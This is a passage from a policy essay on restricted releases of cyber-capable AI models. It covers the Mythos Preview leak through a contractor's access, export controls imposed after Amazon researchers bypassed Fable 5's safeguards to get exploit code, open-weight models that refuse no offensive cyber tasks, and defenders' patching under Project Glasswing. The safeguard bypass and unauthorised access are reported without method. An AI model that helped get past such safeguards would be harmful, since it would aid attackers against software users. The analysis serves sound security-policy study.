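| Ordinary users | 100,000 | 50% | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Casual misusers | 900 | 90% | 5% | 1 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Criminal groups | 90 | 20% | 40% | 10 | 360 | 288 |
| State-backed teams | 10 | 0% | 60% | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 50% | – | – | 1,005 | 892.5 |

The block halves the number of users and cuts the number of misusers by 83%, from 1,000 to 172. Expected harm falls by only 11%, because the ten state-backed teams do most of the damage and all of them get past the block.

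The result changes if the block also hampers the people who get past it. Suppose that lost accounts and poor-quality resold models reduce every remaining misuser's chance of success by a quarter. Expected harm then falls to about 669, 33% less than without the block, and disrupting misusers contributes twice as much to that reduction as keeping them out. That would favour spending money on finding and closing misusers' accounts over adding more checks at sign-up.

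A block's value also depends on how much damage an unskilled person can do. If each success by a casual misuser did ten units of harm instead of one, and everything else stayed as in the table, the block would cut expected harm from 1,410 to 933, or by 34%. If AI is closing the gap between lone criminals and state hackers, as Anthropic concludes, blocks would become more valuable, as long as casual misusers still gave up when they met one. The block would still shut out about 60 ordinary users for each misuser it stopped.

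## Do releases to chosen users hold, and how much time do they buy?

Outsiders were using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it, even though it was released only to chosen users. It is the best-documented example of a restricted release, which ought to be much harder to get past than a regional block because it shuts out everyone the developer hasn't chosen, not just people from certain places. The known leak was small, and over the following weeks defenders found far more software flaws than they could fix.

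### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that OpenAI's policy director expected the technology to be good enough for disinformation within a year or two. The company therefore released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with partners, so that people could study the effects of each stage. There was little they could fix in the meantime, because propaganda exploits readers' habits, which no company can fix.

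Software flaws can be fixed, so Mythos Preview is a better test of the argument that delay helps defenders. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. In testing, it had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. It had also written working attacks, including one that combined four browser flaws to escape the protections that isolate a web page from the rest of the computer. Anthropic engineers with no security training ran it overnight and had complete attacks by morning.

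Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, was to give them a head start. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

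Anthropic didn't publish a full list of those it gave access to Mythos, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, was reportedly not among them, although the National Security Agency was already using the model.

### How outsiders got in

The outsiders belonged to a private group on Discord, a chat service, where they gathered information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg first reported the story two weeks after they gained access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access. They guessed the model's location using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training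 company. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They had apparently used the model for nothing more harmful than building simple websites.

The group could guess an address because Anthropic's addresses followed a pattern, and Kerckhoffs's principle warns against relying on this kind of obscurity. The contractor's working access was a separate failure. A long random address might not have prevented it, because a contractor can look up an address or hear it from a colleague. The guess alone might not have been enough, since the group reportedly got in partly through the contractor's access.

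It isn't clear whether the contractor had permission to use this model. If not, the hidden address may have been the only thing stopping anyone with a login to the contractor's systems from using Mythos Preview, and a simple permissions check would have kept the group out. If the contractor did have permission, an authorised user let friends in, and Anthropic would have needed monitoring to catch it.

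Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It had no evidence that the access had affected its own core systems or gone beyond that contractor. The company doesn't appear to have published what the investigation found.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought such a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. Even if each of 5,000 people had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 34% within a month and 99% within a year.

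Lindner also thought China had probably obtained the model already, but his only reason was that a random Discord group had gained access. One leak does limited damage unless the user passes access on to many others, as resellers do. But the Discord group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, and Anthropic's statement suggests the company may have learned of the problem from the journalists.

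### Limits by government order

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government issued an order that led the company to shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreigner, even one of its own employees, access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had never before treated remote use of a model as an export.

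The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, presents the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that the government imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor flaws, all previously known.

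Anthropic later found that less capable models could find the same flaws, which supports its account. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. The order left those models available, so withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep these particular abilities from attackers.

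The order makes more sense as a precaution. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, so a broader bypass could have given the public abilities that other models lacked. Nobody had found such a bypass by the end of June. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests.

Security experts objected in an open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. SC Media reported that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the letter, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that it had 76 signatures by the Monday after the order. The signatories wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. They considered Anthropic's strongest models good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and many of them used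 other models for the same work every day.

Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was exploitable, but only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully automated attacks (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). If he was right, the letter was a strong argument for leaving Fable 5 available but a weaker one against restricting Mythos.

The order also cut off defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted. On June 26, the government let some US organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, two weeks after they lost access. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

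OpenAI accepted a milder limit at the government's request. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, 20 according to Quartz (2026), and officials approved each one individually. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this routine because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. The public release followed on July 9, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026).

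Thirteen days gave officials some time to test the model and its safeguards, but gave defenders very little time to patch flaws. Anthropic says patching one serious flaw takes two weeks on average.

### How long before attackers catch up

A restricted release stops buying time once attackers can get equal help another way:

*time bought = (date an attacker gets the model or an equal one) − (date the developer would otherwise have released it)*

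How long a release to chosen users delays misuse depends on the attacker. The restriction would have delayed the Discord group by less than a day if they had wanted to attack someone. Other attackers had to wait for a comparable public model whose safeguards they could beat, or for an open-weight model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol became public 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI reported that Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. In early June, Anthropic had predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

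However, three months is probably an underestimate of the time gained, because attackers still had to get past GPT-5.6's safeguards, and in OpenAI's tests the model didn't produce a complete attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself.

Attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and some of these models have few to begin with. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

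How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on what researchers measure. In overall ability, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, according to an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and one of six to ten months through most of 2025.

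The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results may be closer to what an attacker would experience.

For Mythos Preview, the cybersecurity gap is the relevant one. Adding six to seven months to April 7 suggests that attackers would have had an equally good open-weight model by October or early November 2026. This estimate is rough because the gap is an average and Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. The restriction may also have slowed competitors. Some Chinese developers allegedly train on Claude's answers, which they get through resellers and fraudulent accounts, and they have fewer answers to copy when a model has few users.

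### What defenders did with the time

After a month, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their software that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (May 22, 2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them high or critical.

In the clearest example of repairs, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the weaker Claude Opus 4.6.

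Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows what had happened to the serious flaws by May 22.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them serious | 6,202 |
| Security specialists had assessed them | 1,752 |
| Specialists confirmed that they were real | 1,587 |
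| Specialists confirmed that they were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The specialists judged 62% of the flaws they checked to be real and serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the full 6,202 would be, and maintainers had patched about 2% of that likely total. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, they had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported to them.

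Anthropic expected many more patches, because maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public. It may also have missed some patches released without an announcement. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Most of the reported flaws were still open, so the two-week average for patching may cover only those that maintainers fixed quickly.

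Companies using a weaker, generally available model patched more vulnerabilities. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were mostly fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. The comparison is loose because the flaws may have been less serious, but it suggests that many defenders needed people to write and check patches more than they needed the strongest model. Mozilla had those people, and the stronger model apparently made a big difference there.

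A patch protects people only after they install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes Mozilla had published into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. So finding and fixing a flaw during the head start from a limited release may not be enough if the update takes too long to reach users.

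Nearly all the figures on Glasswing come from Anthropic and its partners, who have an interest in its success. The figures cover flaws found and fixed, but nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the repairs prevented.

### Weighing the delay against its costs

How much excluded defenders lose depends largely on whether the model leaks. If it doesn't, attackers also have to wait for it, so an excluded hospital is in much the same position as after an open release, only later. If it does leak, the hospital may face attackers who have a better tool than its own staff.

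The table gives a simple estimate of how much total harm a developer prevents by releasing a model to chosen defenders first instead of to everyone on the first day. In this calculation, the chosen defenders look after half of the software at risk. Defenders with the model repair a fixed share of their remaining flaws each month, and excluded defenders repair nothing until they get it. Attackers with the model do harm in proportion to the flaws still open.

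| Head start | Flaws repaired each month | Harm avoided with no leak | Harm avoided if attackers responsible for 20% of the harm get early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 23% | 13% |
| 3 months | 10% | 14% | 8% |
| 6 months | 2% | 6% | 3% |

The inputs are all invented, but the results show that a leaky restriction can still be worthwhile. In the first row, it is a net benefit unless attackers with early access cause more than about 44% of the harm. The speed of repairs matters even more, since six months of restricted access with slow repairs achieves less than three months with fast ones. The early open-source figures look more like the slow case.

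The calculation assumes that excluded defenders do nothing while they wait, which is too pessimistic when they can use other models. It also assumes that the model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. That was plausible for Mythos Preview in April, but much less so for what Amazon had obtained from Fable 5 in June. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore had most of the drawbacks of a restricted release and few of the benefits.

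Developers can reduce the harm of excluding defenders by admitting more of them. In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the strongest tools. But each additional user is another possible source of leaks, so security for a group that large couldn't depend on every user avoiding mistakes.

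Excluding whole countries has another drawback. RUSI warns that if Washington can cut off foreign governments' access to American models overnight, those governments may rely more on open-weight models, which no developer can monitor or withdraw.

Anthropic now combines wider access with individual checks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply to use its most capable models through verification programmes, while the general public gets Fable models with stronger safeguards. This resembles Wybitul's proposal to tie sensitive abilities to credentials. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which gives it a chance to notice misuse of valid accounts.
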